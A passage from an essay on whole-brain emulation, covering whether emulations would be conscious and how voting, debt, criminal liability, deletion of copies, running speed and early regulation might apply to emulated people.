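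Functionalists can reply with a variation on the basketball game. Suppose that the chips in the man's head are only relays, and that a conventional computer in the next room does the work of all his neurons. IIT implies that he has lost almost all experience, even though he still praises the uniforms. Anyone who found Chalmers's argument convincing will take this as evidence against IIT. Its supporters may be less troubled, because the theory already predicts sudden jumps of a kind that Chalmers thinks don't occur in nature. Tononi and Koch say that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain, one mind would at some point suddenly become two.

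IIT also attributes a trace of experience to a simple light sensor with a memory, but almost none to a computer that emulates a physicist. These claims are consistent, but they are a reason to want strong evidence before relying on IIT to dismiss the idea that emulations are conscious. The claim about computers follows from the theory's starting assumptions, and no experiment on brains has tested it directly.

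*Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people in the hope of reviving them, reports a disagreement over whether an emulation need only compute what the brain's components do or must have the same physical interactions between its parts. Neuromorphic hardware would satisfy more theories of consciousness, but not those that require living cells.

### Living bodies

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that computation of any kind is enough for consciousness, which he argues depends on our nature as living organisms. A living body must keep its temperature, blood sugar and oxygen within narrow limits or it dies, and on this kind of view, feelings such as hunger and fear are closely connected to this regulation. A program can track a number labelled "blood sugar", but nothing in the computer starves when the number falls.

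Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on current trends but more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. An emulation would be organised as much like a brain as any machine could be, so his argument counts less against it than against a chatbot. But it would have no metabolism, so Seth could still think it lacks what matters most. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, a 2026 paper, classes his position as "substrate flexibility", a view between functionalism and the claim that only biological tissue can support consciousness.

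Functionalists ask why the regulation has to be chemical. An emulation could have a simulated body whose state affected its mood, attention and survival as a real body's does. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) accepts that simulated and biological regulation differ physically, but points out that this difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Dialysis and a ventilator already take over some of a patient's bodily regulation without seeming to make her less conscious. Her neurons are still alive, though, and Seth could say that this is what matters.

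Seth's view would be easier to assess if he named one property that consciousness requires and no computer could have. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner supports research into views like Seth's but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If engineers could build those properties into a machine, Seth's argument would be a reason to design emulations differently, but it would not rule out conscious ones.

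### How much detail

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) asks whether copying a brain's wiring would reproduce the mind at all. A connectome, the map of that wiring, leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In the nematode worm, these chemicals act on every neuron and every synapse, and some can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. The connectome also leaves out testosterone, which affects aggression.

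Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. Consciousness may depend on the biological material, in which case emulations will not have it. Or it may depend on functions carried out below the level of the neuron, perhaps by individual molecules, in which case emulation might be possible but would need far more information. He claims only that the biological theory remains one of the few serious candidates, not that it is true.

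One piece of evidence for the biological theory comes from an experiment in which subjects glimpse three rows of four letters. If a signal afterwards indicates one row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. When asked for all twelve letters, they can still name only three or four. Block infers that they experienced all the letters but could not hold on to most of them long enough to report them, so experience can't simply be information that is available for report. That would count against the global workspace theory, a popular functionalist theory that identifies consciousness with such availability. It is less of a problem for emulations, because an accurate emulation of the subject's visual system would hold the unreported letters for just as long as the subject did, and a functionalist could count that short-lived activity as the experience.

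In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson replies that discussions of emulation, including Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop, have always allowed for detail inside neurons, and that needing more of it only means waiting longer. He also rejects Mandelbaum's suggestion that emulations without feelings would lack real desires and be useless as workers, because employers never find out whether their employees' motives are real and don't need to. A former student of Mandelbaum's objects in a comment that Hanson has missed the point, because Mandelbaum is discussing copies of the wiring alone, which might be sluggish even if the original was energetic.

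The student and Hanson are talking about different machines. A copy that has lost the effects of dopamine will behave differently from its original, and its makers can discover this and add what is missing. Mandelbaum's objection is a good one against running a bare connectome, as most of the fruit fly projects do, but it has much less force against an emulation that already behaves as the original would. Searle, IIT and Seth give reasons to doubt that such an emulation would be conscious, and none of those reasons predicts that it would behave differently.

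### What an emulation would tell us

Sandberg hopes emulations could help settle the question. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that researchers may need to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. He thinks its answers would be philosophically relevant and that reasoning alone won't resolve the question.

Chalmers says there would be no point in running his own experiment, because everyone knows what the subject would say. We can also predict what a faithful emulation would say. Its original would have said that coffee smells good and that a burn hurts, so the emulation will too. Chalmers, Searle and Seth all expect this. Koch told GeekWire that a machine could copy the process by which a brain wakes and says "I'm conscious" and still be "the ultimate deepfake". An accurate emulation of Koch would insist that it could see the room, and might then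 remember arguing that computers see nothing. Even if this led it to give up IIT, that would show only how Koch's brain responds to such a situation.

Under Bayes' rule, an emulation's report multiplies the odds that it is conscious by the probability of that report if it is conscious, divided by the probability if it isn't. A faithful emulation will almost certainly say it is conscious whether or not it is, so this factor is about 1, and someone who began with odds of one in ten should end with odds of one in ten. An unexpected report would be more useful. If the emulation said that colours looked flat or that its left hand felt like somebody else's, its makers would know that the model had a fault, and perhaps where to look for it.

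*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a systematic way to find such faults. It defines "fidelity" as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. Some of its tests compare network activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is synchronised. If the computer updates the model too infrequently, neurons may fire together when they should not, an error that disappears as updates become more frequent. Other tests compare behaviour, using puzzles, memory tasks, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and questions about events in the person's own past. The emulation should perform as the original would, not as well as possible, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

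These tests can detect serious damage. If software misses connections while tracing the brain, the emulation may lose some memories and show a kind of amnesia. Other faults may go unnoticed because some processes in cells affect behaviour too subtly to be detected without a special test. Uploading might also change someone's wishes and personality, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the emulation first wakes. They say a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient for fidelity, and they set aside the arguments about consciousness.

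Comparing an emulation's internal activity with the original brain's can rule out some systems that only imitate the brain's behavior. Tononi and Koch describe a network in which signals travel only forwards, which could in principle give the same answers as a human brain for a limited time while having no phi at all. It would pass a conversation test but fail a comparison of neural activity. If an emulation passed both kinds of test, the only remaining doubts would be whether consciousness depends on the hardware or on living tissue, which no test score could settle. Fidelity tests would still be worth requiring, because an emulation that fails them may be a person in distress.

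### The mouse's tail

Since tests can't settle whether an emulation is conscious, people who work with emulations will have to act without knowing. Animal emulations will probably come first, and *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) offers a "principle of analogy" for treating them. Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental life as the real animal, and treat it accordingly. If an experiment would be wrong to perform on a mouse because it causes pain, it would also be wrong to perform on an emulated mouse, unless there were good evidence that the emulation felt nothing.

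Sandberg writes that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching a simulated one. This is a point about the person doing the pinching, and it could hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing. It may therefore appeal to people who accept what Sandberg, quoted in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, calls indirect theories. On those theories, animals don't matter for their own sake, but people should treat them well because cruelty to animals affects how we treat humans. A researcher who triggered the pain response by changing a number in a file, without seeing a mouse, might have no cruel impulse. Sandberg's wider argument still covers this case, because he recommends playing safe for the animal's sake.

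The principle can be easy to follow. Sandberg suggests using virtual painkillers, or leaving the pain system out of the model where the research doesn't need it. According to Gizmodo, researchers might also have to improve a virtual environment that was too boring. The principle is harder to follow if the experiment is about pain, because a painkiller would defeat the purpose. Researchers would then have to justify the suffering as they would with live mice.

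The principle is harder to apply to a crude model. It isn't clear, for instance, how far the analogy with a living fly extends to Eon's simulated one. Sandberg first thought about the problem when he switched off his office computer and realised that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on every day. A reasonable extension of his principle would require more care as a model reproduces more of the animal, starting well before it could be called a complete emulation.

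Sandberg also thinks it is better to assume that human emulations feel, even if people have doubts. He says that early scans may produce emulations with brain damage, and that the people who make them would have a duty to look after them.

### A 10 per cent chance and a million emulations

It is easy to assume that emulations feel when acting on the assumption costs little, but when it costs more, people have to consider how likely it is to be true. Suppose a company runs a million emulations in conditions that would make humans miserable, and could provide decent conditions for $500 per emulation each year. A manager thinks there is a 10% chance that emulations are conscious. On that estimate, decent conditions would save an expected 100,000 people from a year of misery for $500 million, or $5,000 each. Few people would refuse to spend that much to spare a human employee such a year.

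More generally, the improvement is worthwhile if p × b is greater than c, where p is the probability that emulations are conscious, b is the value of sparing one person the misery, and c is the cost per emulation. If sparing a person a year of misery is worth $50,000, the company should pay whenever p is above 1%. The manager's 10% is not high, since the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were much more confident that brain simulations could have experiences in principle.

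The manager is 90% sure that emulations feel nothing, but that doesn't justify spending nothing on them, just as a 90% chance that a building is empty wouldn't justify demolishing it. She may also be wrong to treat consciousness as the only question. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that reasoning and having plans are enough for moral status, even without experience, the total chance that her emulations matter is 10% plus 20% of the remaining 90%, or 28%.

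Describing a one-in-ten chance of a million victims as an expected 100,000 can also be misleading. The same theory of consciousness applies to every emulation in the building, so either all million are suffering or none are. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters might consider that risk worse than the certainty of 100,000 victims.

Maximising expected value is harder to accept when humans bear the harm. In a flood, rescuers might be able to protect either a town of 20,000 people or a data centre running a million emulations that have no backups, but not both. If there is a 10% chance that the emulations are conscious, the data centre contains an expected 100,000 people, so the calculation favours saving it, as it would at any probability above 2%. Yet there is a 90% chance that the rescuers would be letting 20,000 people drown to save machines that feel nothing.

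Emulations are easy to copy, so much smaller probabilities could lead to the same result. With ten billion emulations, a probability of one in 100,000 also gives an expected 100,000 people. Even someone almost certain that Searle is right would have to put the data centre first, and a company could strengthen its claim to public money by starting more copies. The problem extends beyond emulations, since anyone who gives IIT a small chance of being true might have to worry about the world's light sensors. Critics conclude that a method that lets remote possibilities outweigh the needs of actual people can't be right.

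One answer is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, but this one would keep remote possibilities, such as conscious light sensors, from dominating decisions. It wouldn't justify ignoring emulations. Bradley and Saad consider a probability below 1% unreasonable for Emma, and she is a stranger case than an accurate copy of one person.

Another answer is to forbid sacrificing people who are certainly conscious for beings who may not be. The rescuers would then protect the town, but the company would still have to spend $500 on each emulation, since that costs only money. Most people would probably agree with both results. But the rule becomes hard to defend as the evidence that emulations are conscious gets stronger. If the chance that they are conscious rose to 95%, letting a million of them die to save 20,000 humans would look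 like prejudice. Limiting the number of emulations would make such choices rarer, which is another reason for Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice not to create beings whose moral status is unclear.

### What could change people's minds

The dispute about detail is the one that experiments are most likely to settle. Researchers could emulate a small animal with and without its neuromodulators and see which version learns, sleeps and looks for food as the living animal does. If behaviour depended on events inside single molecules, Mandelbaum would be right that emulation is much further off than its supporters think. If a simpler model passed every test, his doubts about the connectome would matter less, though the result would not affect the biological theory.

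Studies of human brains can test IIT against its rivals. Koch, one of IIT's best-known supporters, says in Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* that two of three experiments in one comparison clearly favoured the back of the brain over the prefrontal cortex as the place where consciousness arises. The results provoked a letter from critics who called the theory untestable. Even after a clear result, functionalists could still say that consciousness depends on what the back of the brain does, and that a computer could do the same. A failed prediction would be more decisive. If people who were plainly awake and talking scored low on IIT's measures, we would have little reason to trust what the theory implies about computers.

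Brain implants may influence more people's views than either kind of study. Suppose a woman loses part of her visual cortex and receives a chip designed to send the same signals as the lost tissue. If the chip worked as designed, it could not change what she said. A report that one side of the world had gone dark, although she could still name everything there, would therefore point to a fault in the chip. If she said that everything looked normal, that would not settle the question, because all sides expect her to say so. Her family would probably believe her anyway, and if millions of people had such implants, the claim that silicon can't contribute to experience might lose most of its supporters without anyone having disproved it.

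## What copying and speed do to votes, debts and punishment

Even if everyone agreed that emulations were conscious, a country would not know how to hold an election that included them. If an emulated citizen and all her copies kept copying themselves, there would be 16,777,216 of her after 24 doublings, enough to outvote an electorate of ten million. If each cost $10 an hour to run, running them all for an hour on polling day would cost about $168 million, well below what an American presidential campaign spends.

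Electoral law depends on voters being unable to copy themselves, debt law on a borrower remaining one person, and prison sentences on a year being equally long for everyone. These assumptions fail whichever view of emulations one holds. All 16.8 million copies can claim the same entry on the electoral roll if they continue their original's life, or an entry each if they are new people. People who expect emulations to rule still have to explain how emulations would choose their leaders. Treating emulations as property, or denying them personhood, stops them voting, but a court must still decide who pays when one of several identical copies commits fraud.

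### One person, one vote

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. Parents can already have many children, but those children can't vote for 18 years and often support a different party when they do. A copy of an adult could vote on the day it starts running, and at first it would agree with its maker about almost everything.

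Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Someone who copied herself might have to share her vote with her copies. After 24 doublings, each would have about one seventeen-millionth of a vote, and the group would still have one vote in total.

Splitting one vote among a person's copies seems fair while the copies are a week old. Twenty years later, one may be a nurse and another a soldier, with opposite views on most things, and each would have less say than any human neighbour because of a decision somebody else made. A party could also abuse the rule by stealing an opponent's file and running a million copies, which would cut her vote to about a millionth. The law could instead take the copies' shares from the vote of whoever ordered the copying, but a company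 has no vote to take them from.

Limits on copying would let everyone who exists keep a full vote. The permits and bonds that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for protecting welfare budgets could also protect elections, but only if they were strict. Even if the law allowed each emulation just one copy a year, one citizen's copies would outnumber the ten million after 24 years. People who never come to exist have no complaint, so the burden falls on emulations who want to copy themselves but aren't allowed to, while humans can have as many children as they like.

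Some people will copy themselves illegally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive to make them. This would penalise the copies for their maker's crime, much as many countries once prevented children born outside marriage from inheriting.

A country could instead make each copy wait before voting, as children and immigrants do. An 18-year wait would give copies time to form their own opinions. But a copy of a fifty-year-old judge already has adult judgement, and the wait would delay bulk voting by copies without preventing it. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or the years an emulation experiences. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week, but if the law counted calendar years, she would wait 18,000 years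 of her own time to vote.

Separate chambers would protect humans however few they were. Humans would elect one chamber, emulations would elect the other, and a law would need the consent of both. In a country with ten million humans and a billion emulations, each human's vote would carry a hundred times as much weight as an emulation's. Lebanon similarly divides its parliament equally between Christians and Muslims, and it has held no official census since 1932, partly because the result might upset the arrangement. One emulation could still take over the emulations' chamber by making enough copies of itself, so preventing that would require another remedy.

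Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a thousand copies, each at a thousandth of human speed, would cost about as much to run as one emulation at human speed. With speed-weighted votes, they would share one vote. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have a thousand votes, and ten thousand such emulations would have as many votes as ten million humans. The rich could also buy votes by buying processors. This would wrong both humans and poor emulations.

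Sharing a vote does least harm to copies that will last only hours or days, but permits are fairer for copies that will go on to live their own lives.

All these schemes except a limit on copying require officials to count emulations, and even that limit requires them to know what counts as a copy. Caviola and Saad note that counting could be hard if several instances of a program run in parallel, merge or erase memories, or lie dormant for long periods. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman are too conservative because they adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories may not survive. This is a good objection for minds that split every morning and merge every night, since it is unclear whether they are one voter or several. It is weaker for copies who separate permanently.

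### Debts, contracts and crimes

Nora, an emulated architect, starts two copies of herself on Monday. On Wednesday she borrows $100,000, signs a contract to design a school and uses a hired robot to set fire to a rival's office. On Friday she starts two more copies. All five women remember Nora's childhood, but only Nora and the Friday copies remember what she did on Wednesday.

Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would need rules for what happens when someone copies one of the parties. He also asked whether copies would be guilty of what their common predecessor did. The Monday copies are easier to judge. They owe nothing for what happened on Wednesday because they didn't borrow, promise or burn anything. What the Friday copies owe depends on the kind of duty.

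If Nora and both Friday copies each owed the full debt, the lender could collect $300,000 on a loan of $100,000. If only Nora owed it, she could avoid repayment by giving the money to a Friday copy and shutting herself down. The law already lets a lender pursue any partner in a business for the whole debt but collect it only once. That rule should apply to a Friday copy who took a share of Nora's assets, but a copy who received nothing should not owe the debt.

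The client paid for one school, so only one woman has to design it. If Nora can't, the duty should pass to a Friday copy who has taken over her practice. The Monday copies could design it equally well, but skill alone doesn't oblige them to. A promise not to do something is different. If Nora agreed on Wednesday to keep the school's security plans secret, both Friday copies know the plans, and both must keep quiet. Otherwise anyone could get round a secrecy clause by making a copy to break it.

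The fire is the hardest part of the case. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the law holds people responsible for what they did years ago, and that two copies may be more closely related to each other than a person is to their much younger self. They suggest that such copies may share responsibilities as well as rights. On that view, the Friday copies are as guilty as Nora, but if copies are new people, they are innocent even though they remember the fire.

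A court that held all three guilty would still have to choose a sentence. Three full terms of 15 years would mean 45 years of prison for one fire. Dividing one term among the three would let criminals shorten their sentences by copying themselves, since with 14 copies Nora would serve only a year.

For the Monday copies, it matters when their memories split from Nora's, not when they started running. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* makes this point with Shriya, an artificial person who stores a backup in March, dies in a parachuting accident in August and is then restored from the backup. Suppose she committed a crime in July. The restored Shriya could argue that nobody would blame a copy started in a second body in March for that crime, and that she differs from such a copy only in having been started later.

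A reader objects that criminals could then escape punishment by reverting to a backup, and would punish the restored Shriya to deter them. The reader would also accept dividing a punishment among many copies, if the criminal cared enough about all of them for the total to deter her. Deterrence is a real concern, but it doesn't make the restored Shriya guilty. A court could take away whatever she gained from the crime, as it would take stolen goods from an innocent heir. If she was already planning the crime in March, the court could also punish her for her part in preparing it.

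Hanson expects all copies of one human, which he calls a clan, to share liability. The Monday copies would help pay for the fire. Medieval England had a similar system, in which men belonged to groups of about ten that paid a fine if they failed to produce a member accused of a crime. Clan liability would give Nora's copies, who know her temper better than anyone, a reason to watch her. It might be tolerable for fines, but sending the Monday copies to prison would be unjust. Bostrom and Shulman add that punishing individual minds may not deter those willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, so the law might have to act against the group's goals or the minds' creators.

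Hanson also suggests that stored copies could help courts establish what someone knew and intended. A court could run the copy of Nora stored on Tuesday and ask whether she was planning a fire. But that would create a sixth woman, who would be questioned about a crime she had not committed. She would then need somewhere to live. Her answers might also count as testimony against herself, which many legal systems don't let courts compel.

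### Ending a copy

In Hanson's forecast, short-lived copies do most of the work, often in tasks that take about an hour, and end or retire by the close of the working day. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although nobody keeps what the copies learned. Hanson expects emulations to regard such an ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Similarly, patients under some sedatives can talk to the surgeon during an operation and remember nothing afterwards, and few of them think that anyone died.

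In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces our hatred of murder to a revulsion at irreplaceable loss. If other copies of an emulation exist, deleting one "seems at worst like property damage", because someone can restore it. But this argument applies only to a copy that has just started running. After an hour, it has had thoughts that no other copy has had and that an earlier backup doesn't contain.

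Losing an hour is still a much smaller loss than losing a life. Schwitzgebel wonders whether Shriya's five lost months are more like amnesia than death. If her last backup were from age five, the loss would be much more like death, so he asks whether death might become a matter of degree. Sandberg similarly speaks of "partial deaths".

However, the copy about to end may disagree. An editor might agree at two o'clock that a copy of her will check a manuscript for an hour and then stop. At five to three, the copy might ask to go on living because she has thought of a novel she badly wants to write. A patient who consented to a medical trial can still withdraw halfway through. The copy has at least as good a claim to withdraw, because the editor who wants to hold her to the agreement will survive either way. Sandberg raises a harsher example, in which an emulation volunteers for a painful and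 lethal experiment because a backup will replace the copy that suffers. If that copy begs the researchers to stop, remembering that she volunteered will hardly comfort her.

Shulman and Bostrom describe short-lived copies as mature minds that could live a long time but are expected to live very briefly. If dying young is a great deprivation, they say, these copies may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives. Hanson expects competition to favour emulations who don't mind ending soon, so few copies might ask to continue. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent protects people poorly when one unusually compliant person can copy herself into a huge exploited underclass. A copy who is content to stop after an hour probably loses little, but one who objects is asking not to be killed, and her maker's earlier agreement shouldn't override her objection.

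Letting a copy keep running need not cost much. If an emulation costs $10 an hour to run at human speed, a copy could retire at a thousandth of that speed for a cent an hour, or about $88 a year. But if the original made ten copies a day and all of them retired, after a year there would be 3,650 retirees, who would cost about $320,000 a year to support. That is more than three times the cost of running the original at human speed.

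Archiving is cheaper, and it stores a copy's state so that someone can restart her later, whereas deletion destroys it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of the most advanced AI systems whenever an instance ends, and think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the running budget on this. If that is too expensive, they would keep enough information to recreate the state exactly. For the editor's copy, this could be that afternoon's starting file and a record of everything that reached her senses, but recreating her would mean running the hour again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience, so on their view, recreating a copy who had spent the hour in pain would produce a second hour of pain.

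Archiving a copy does her little good if nobody restarts her, and it threatens a copy who wants to stop for good. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies who objected to being reloaded. The best default is therefore to archive a copy unless she asks to be deleted. She can't reasonably demand that her maker delete the file she started from, since the maker may need it as a backup. But the ban should also stop the maker from running that file again for the work she refused.

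### A thousand times faster

At 1,000 times human speed, one hour lasts about 42 days for an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation faster doesn't reduce the experience it produces. In a separate paper, Shulman and Bostrom measure the benefit of a longer life in subjective time, the time an emulation lives through. By that measure, ordinary legal time limits would be very harsh for a fast emulation.

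In England and Wales, police can usually hold a suspect for up to 24 hours without charge. For an emulation at this speed, that is about two years and nine months. If her trial began six months after her arrest, she would wait 500 years. An emulated judge could hear the case at her speed, but human jurors and witnesses could not keep up. The court could slow her to human speed or pause her, so that the wait would seem short or take no time. But if her husband and friends kept running at their usual speed, they would spend 500 years without her.

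Prison sentences have the same problem. If a judge sentences her to ten years, she serves 10,000 subjective years if the sentence is counted in calendar time, but is free in under four days if it is counted in subjective time. In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered using speed to make punishments harsher. At a million times human speed, an uploaded criminal could serve 1,000 years in less than nine hours, at little cost to the taxpayer. Roache later added a note saying she doesn't advocate this. She also doubts that philosophers will ever settle whether the uploaded criminal would be the same person as the original.

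One reader told Roache that making the extra years bad enough to count as punishment would be psychological torture. Another pointed out that whips and racks already exist, and that states which refuse to use them have decided that punishment need not match the suffering the crime caused. Roache answered that some harsher sentences may still be humane. A thousand years at that speed seems far from humane. A visitor who spoke for one minute would take almost two years of the prisoner's time, so unless other emulations ran alongside him, he would spend the millennium in solitary confinement.

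Running every prisoner at human speed would make a subjective year equal a calendar year, and it would be fair to an emulation whose family and victims were human. But if her husband ran at 1,000 times human speed, he would live through 10,000 years during her ten-year sentence. If the court ran her at his speed instead, a human she had robbed would see her released within a week. No single speed is fair to everyone if the offender, her family and her victims live at different speeds. A sentence would at least have to state how much time the prisoner must experience and how long other people must be protected from her.

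Rules on consent also need to count both the worker's own time and calendar time. A worker who agrees to "a day's work" at 1,000 times human speed may be agreeing to almost three years of it. If a labour inspector asks each January whether she still consents, she experiences a thousand years between visits. Her consent should therefore expire after a fixed period of her own time. The law should also set a minimum cooling-off period in calendar time, because 14 days of her time would pass in 20 minutes, before a human lawyer could read the contract.

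Some events are too quick for any human to supervise. A copy that experiences one hour of life at 1,000 times human speed starts and ends within 3.6 seconds. If she objects to ending, no human could read her objection in time, so the system that runs her would have to archive her automatically and leave the decision for later.

Slow emulations have the opposite problem. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed experiences 30 days' notice of a rent increase as about 43 minutes. Giving her 30 days of her own time would keep the landlord waiting for 82 years. It would be more practical to make the landlord pay to run her at human speed until she decided.

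## What to agree before emulations are common, and how to enforce it

Some rules for emulations are needed early and others can wait, so people on both sides of the debate over timing can be right about different rules. Legislators don't need to decide how much notice of a rent increase to give retired emulations that run slowly until such retirees exist. A rule against deleting emulations is more urgent, because a legislature that passes it ten years late can't bring back anyone whom companies deleted in the meantime.

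### The case for agreeing early

Bradley and Saad think companies could mass-produce emulations soon after the first success, because developing an emulation takes vastly more computing than running one. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions, makes a similar forecast for any conscious software that is profitable and easy to copy.

An example with invented figures shows how strong the pressure to sell copies could be. Suppose a company spends $120 billion on its first emulation, roughly an optimistic estimate of the cost of mapping a human brain, and each copy earns $90 an hour more than she costs to run. If 100,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours a year, the company would recover its money in just under seven years. With a million copies, it would take eight months. This assumes that wages don't fall and that the company keeps everything the copies earn above their running costs,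 which it could do only if they had no right to their own pay. From the day the first emulation woke, the company would therefore have a reason to argue that they had no such right.

Hardly anyone has such a reason yet, which is partly why Bradley and Saad began their argument with an emulation instead of the kind of AI system that companies already sell. Startups such as Eon do hope to build emulations, and people who have paid for brain preservation would gain from generous rights, but these groups are small and want different things. Most voters can't tell whether they will one day own emulations, compete with them for jobs or become one, so they have a selfish reason to prefer fair terms.

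Early discussion may be useful even if it produces no law. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a dramatic breakthrough could make politicians want to act quickly, and that they would then act on whatever ideas were current. A research field takes years to build, so it must exist before the breakthrough to supply better ideas.

Supporters of emulation also want to start early. The Carboncopies foundation insists in its *Ethics Framework* that people must answer questions about identity, moral status and responsibility for an emulation's welfare before the technology matures. The framework's four themes are personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. Access matters because Hanson expects copies of about a thousand people to fill most jobs, and if only the rich could afford scans, the people copied would probably be rich. The foundation invites public comment on the framework,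 and its *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* site has a form for registering ethical concerns.

The framework is too ambitious in requiring answers. Philosophers have argued about personal identity since Locke and are unlikely to settle it in another decade. Legislatures can instead look for rules that work whichever answer is right. For example, a law could end a marriage at the scan and let the couple remarry, which is fair to the wife whether or not the emulation is her husband.

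### The case for waiting

Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that it was too early to call for government regulation of digital minds, given how little anyone knew. They also advised against making many specific, permanent choices early, particularly changes that could remove the will to reverse them. For example, a law might require companies to edit every emulation to approve of human rule. If the law turned out to be a mistake, the emulations would have the most reason to campaign against it, but the editing would have left none of them wanting to.

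Rules meant to protect emulations could also harm them. For example, a legislature might require companies to switch off every emulation's capacity for pain. But people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, and nobody knows what the same change would do to an emulated adult. Nor can legislators ask emulations what they want, because none exist.

In the abstract of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom observe that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. The *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that their later list of propositions relies on such assumptions, calling it "too anthropomorphic". A reply in the discussion of that comment, written from the authors' side, describes the list as the working outline of an abandoned book, not designed for policymakers.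 Shulman and Bostrom begin the list by saying that they put the propositions forward "very tentatively" and do not fully endorse them. The list is therefore more useful for identifying questions a legislature could consider than for drafting a bill.

The argument for waiting to legislate is weaker for emulations than for other digital minds. An accurate emulation of an ordinary woman will have ordinary human wants, so it is easy to predict that she will object to torture, deletion and secret copying. Much less is known about minds that merge every evening or have been heavily edited. Early laws could cover the ordinary case and leave the stranger ones until people have some experience with them.

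Legislators should also weigh the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late. If a ban on secret copying proves too strict, some businesses lose money until the legislature relaxes it, but if it comes ten years too late, an unknown number of people may be running on machines that nobody can find. A sensible early law would require a review once, say, a thousand emulations had each lived for ten years of their own time and could give evidence. The law should stay in force unless the legislature repeals it, because owners could wait for a fixed expiry date to pass.

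### What the public and experts expect

Few surveys have covered emulations, so there is little evidence on public opinion about them. In its 2021 *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asked people to rate their moral concern for several types of AI, including exact digital copies of human brains. These copies received an average rating of 3.33, higher than at least one other type.

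Most of the survey's questions were about sentient AI in general, which presumably includes digital copies of brains, although few respondents may have been thinking of them. About 82% agreed that the law or society should protect sentient AIs from people who would deliberately cause them pain, and 76% wanted to protect them from retaliatory punishment. But about 58% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. These views are consistent, since someone can oppose creating such beings and still want them treated well if they are created.

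*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combined the 2021 results with two rounds of questions from 2023, totaling 3,500 responses from American adults. Moral concern for AI welfare was higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted and rose significantly by 2023.

People seem less supportive of uploading itself. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 and found that they generally opposed future mind-uploading technologies. They also mention psychological research in which Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people for one's own ends, predicted support for uploading. People who approve of uploading wouldn't necessarily volunteer for it, but if the trait were also common among early volunteers, that would be a reason to follow Shulman's advice and test the benevolence of the first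 people scanned, since a company might make millions of copies of them.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how confident they would need to be that an AI system had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. The researchers' average was about 60% and the public's 62%, far above the 1% that Bradley and Saad considered too high a risk to take with Emma. No test is likely to settle whether emulations are conscious, so protection could come very late if voters applied the 60% standard to them, though voters might ask for less proof if the emulation were a former neighbour.

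Caviola and Saad's participants also made forecasts about digital minds of every kind, including emulations. Their median estimates were a 50% chance that a digital mind with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare would exist by 2050, and a 65% chance by 2100. Most of that probability is for minds built with machine learning. Participants who discussed emulation mostly expected it much later, and one cited large brain-simulation projects that had missed their goals.

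The survey's forecasts of rapid population growth assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system, so they are not forecasts about emulations. One participant suggested that brain simulations might face more barriers to rapid multiplication than machine-learning systems. That is plausible if growth depends on scanning more brains, but Bradley and Saad are concerned with copies of an already scanned brain. Participants had mixed views on a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while some opponents feared that delay would mean the first digital minds were created when the stakes were higher.

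### Whoever controls the hardware

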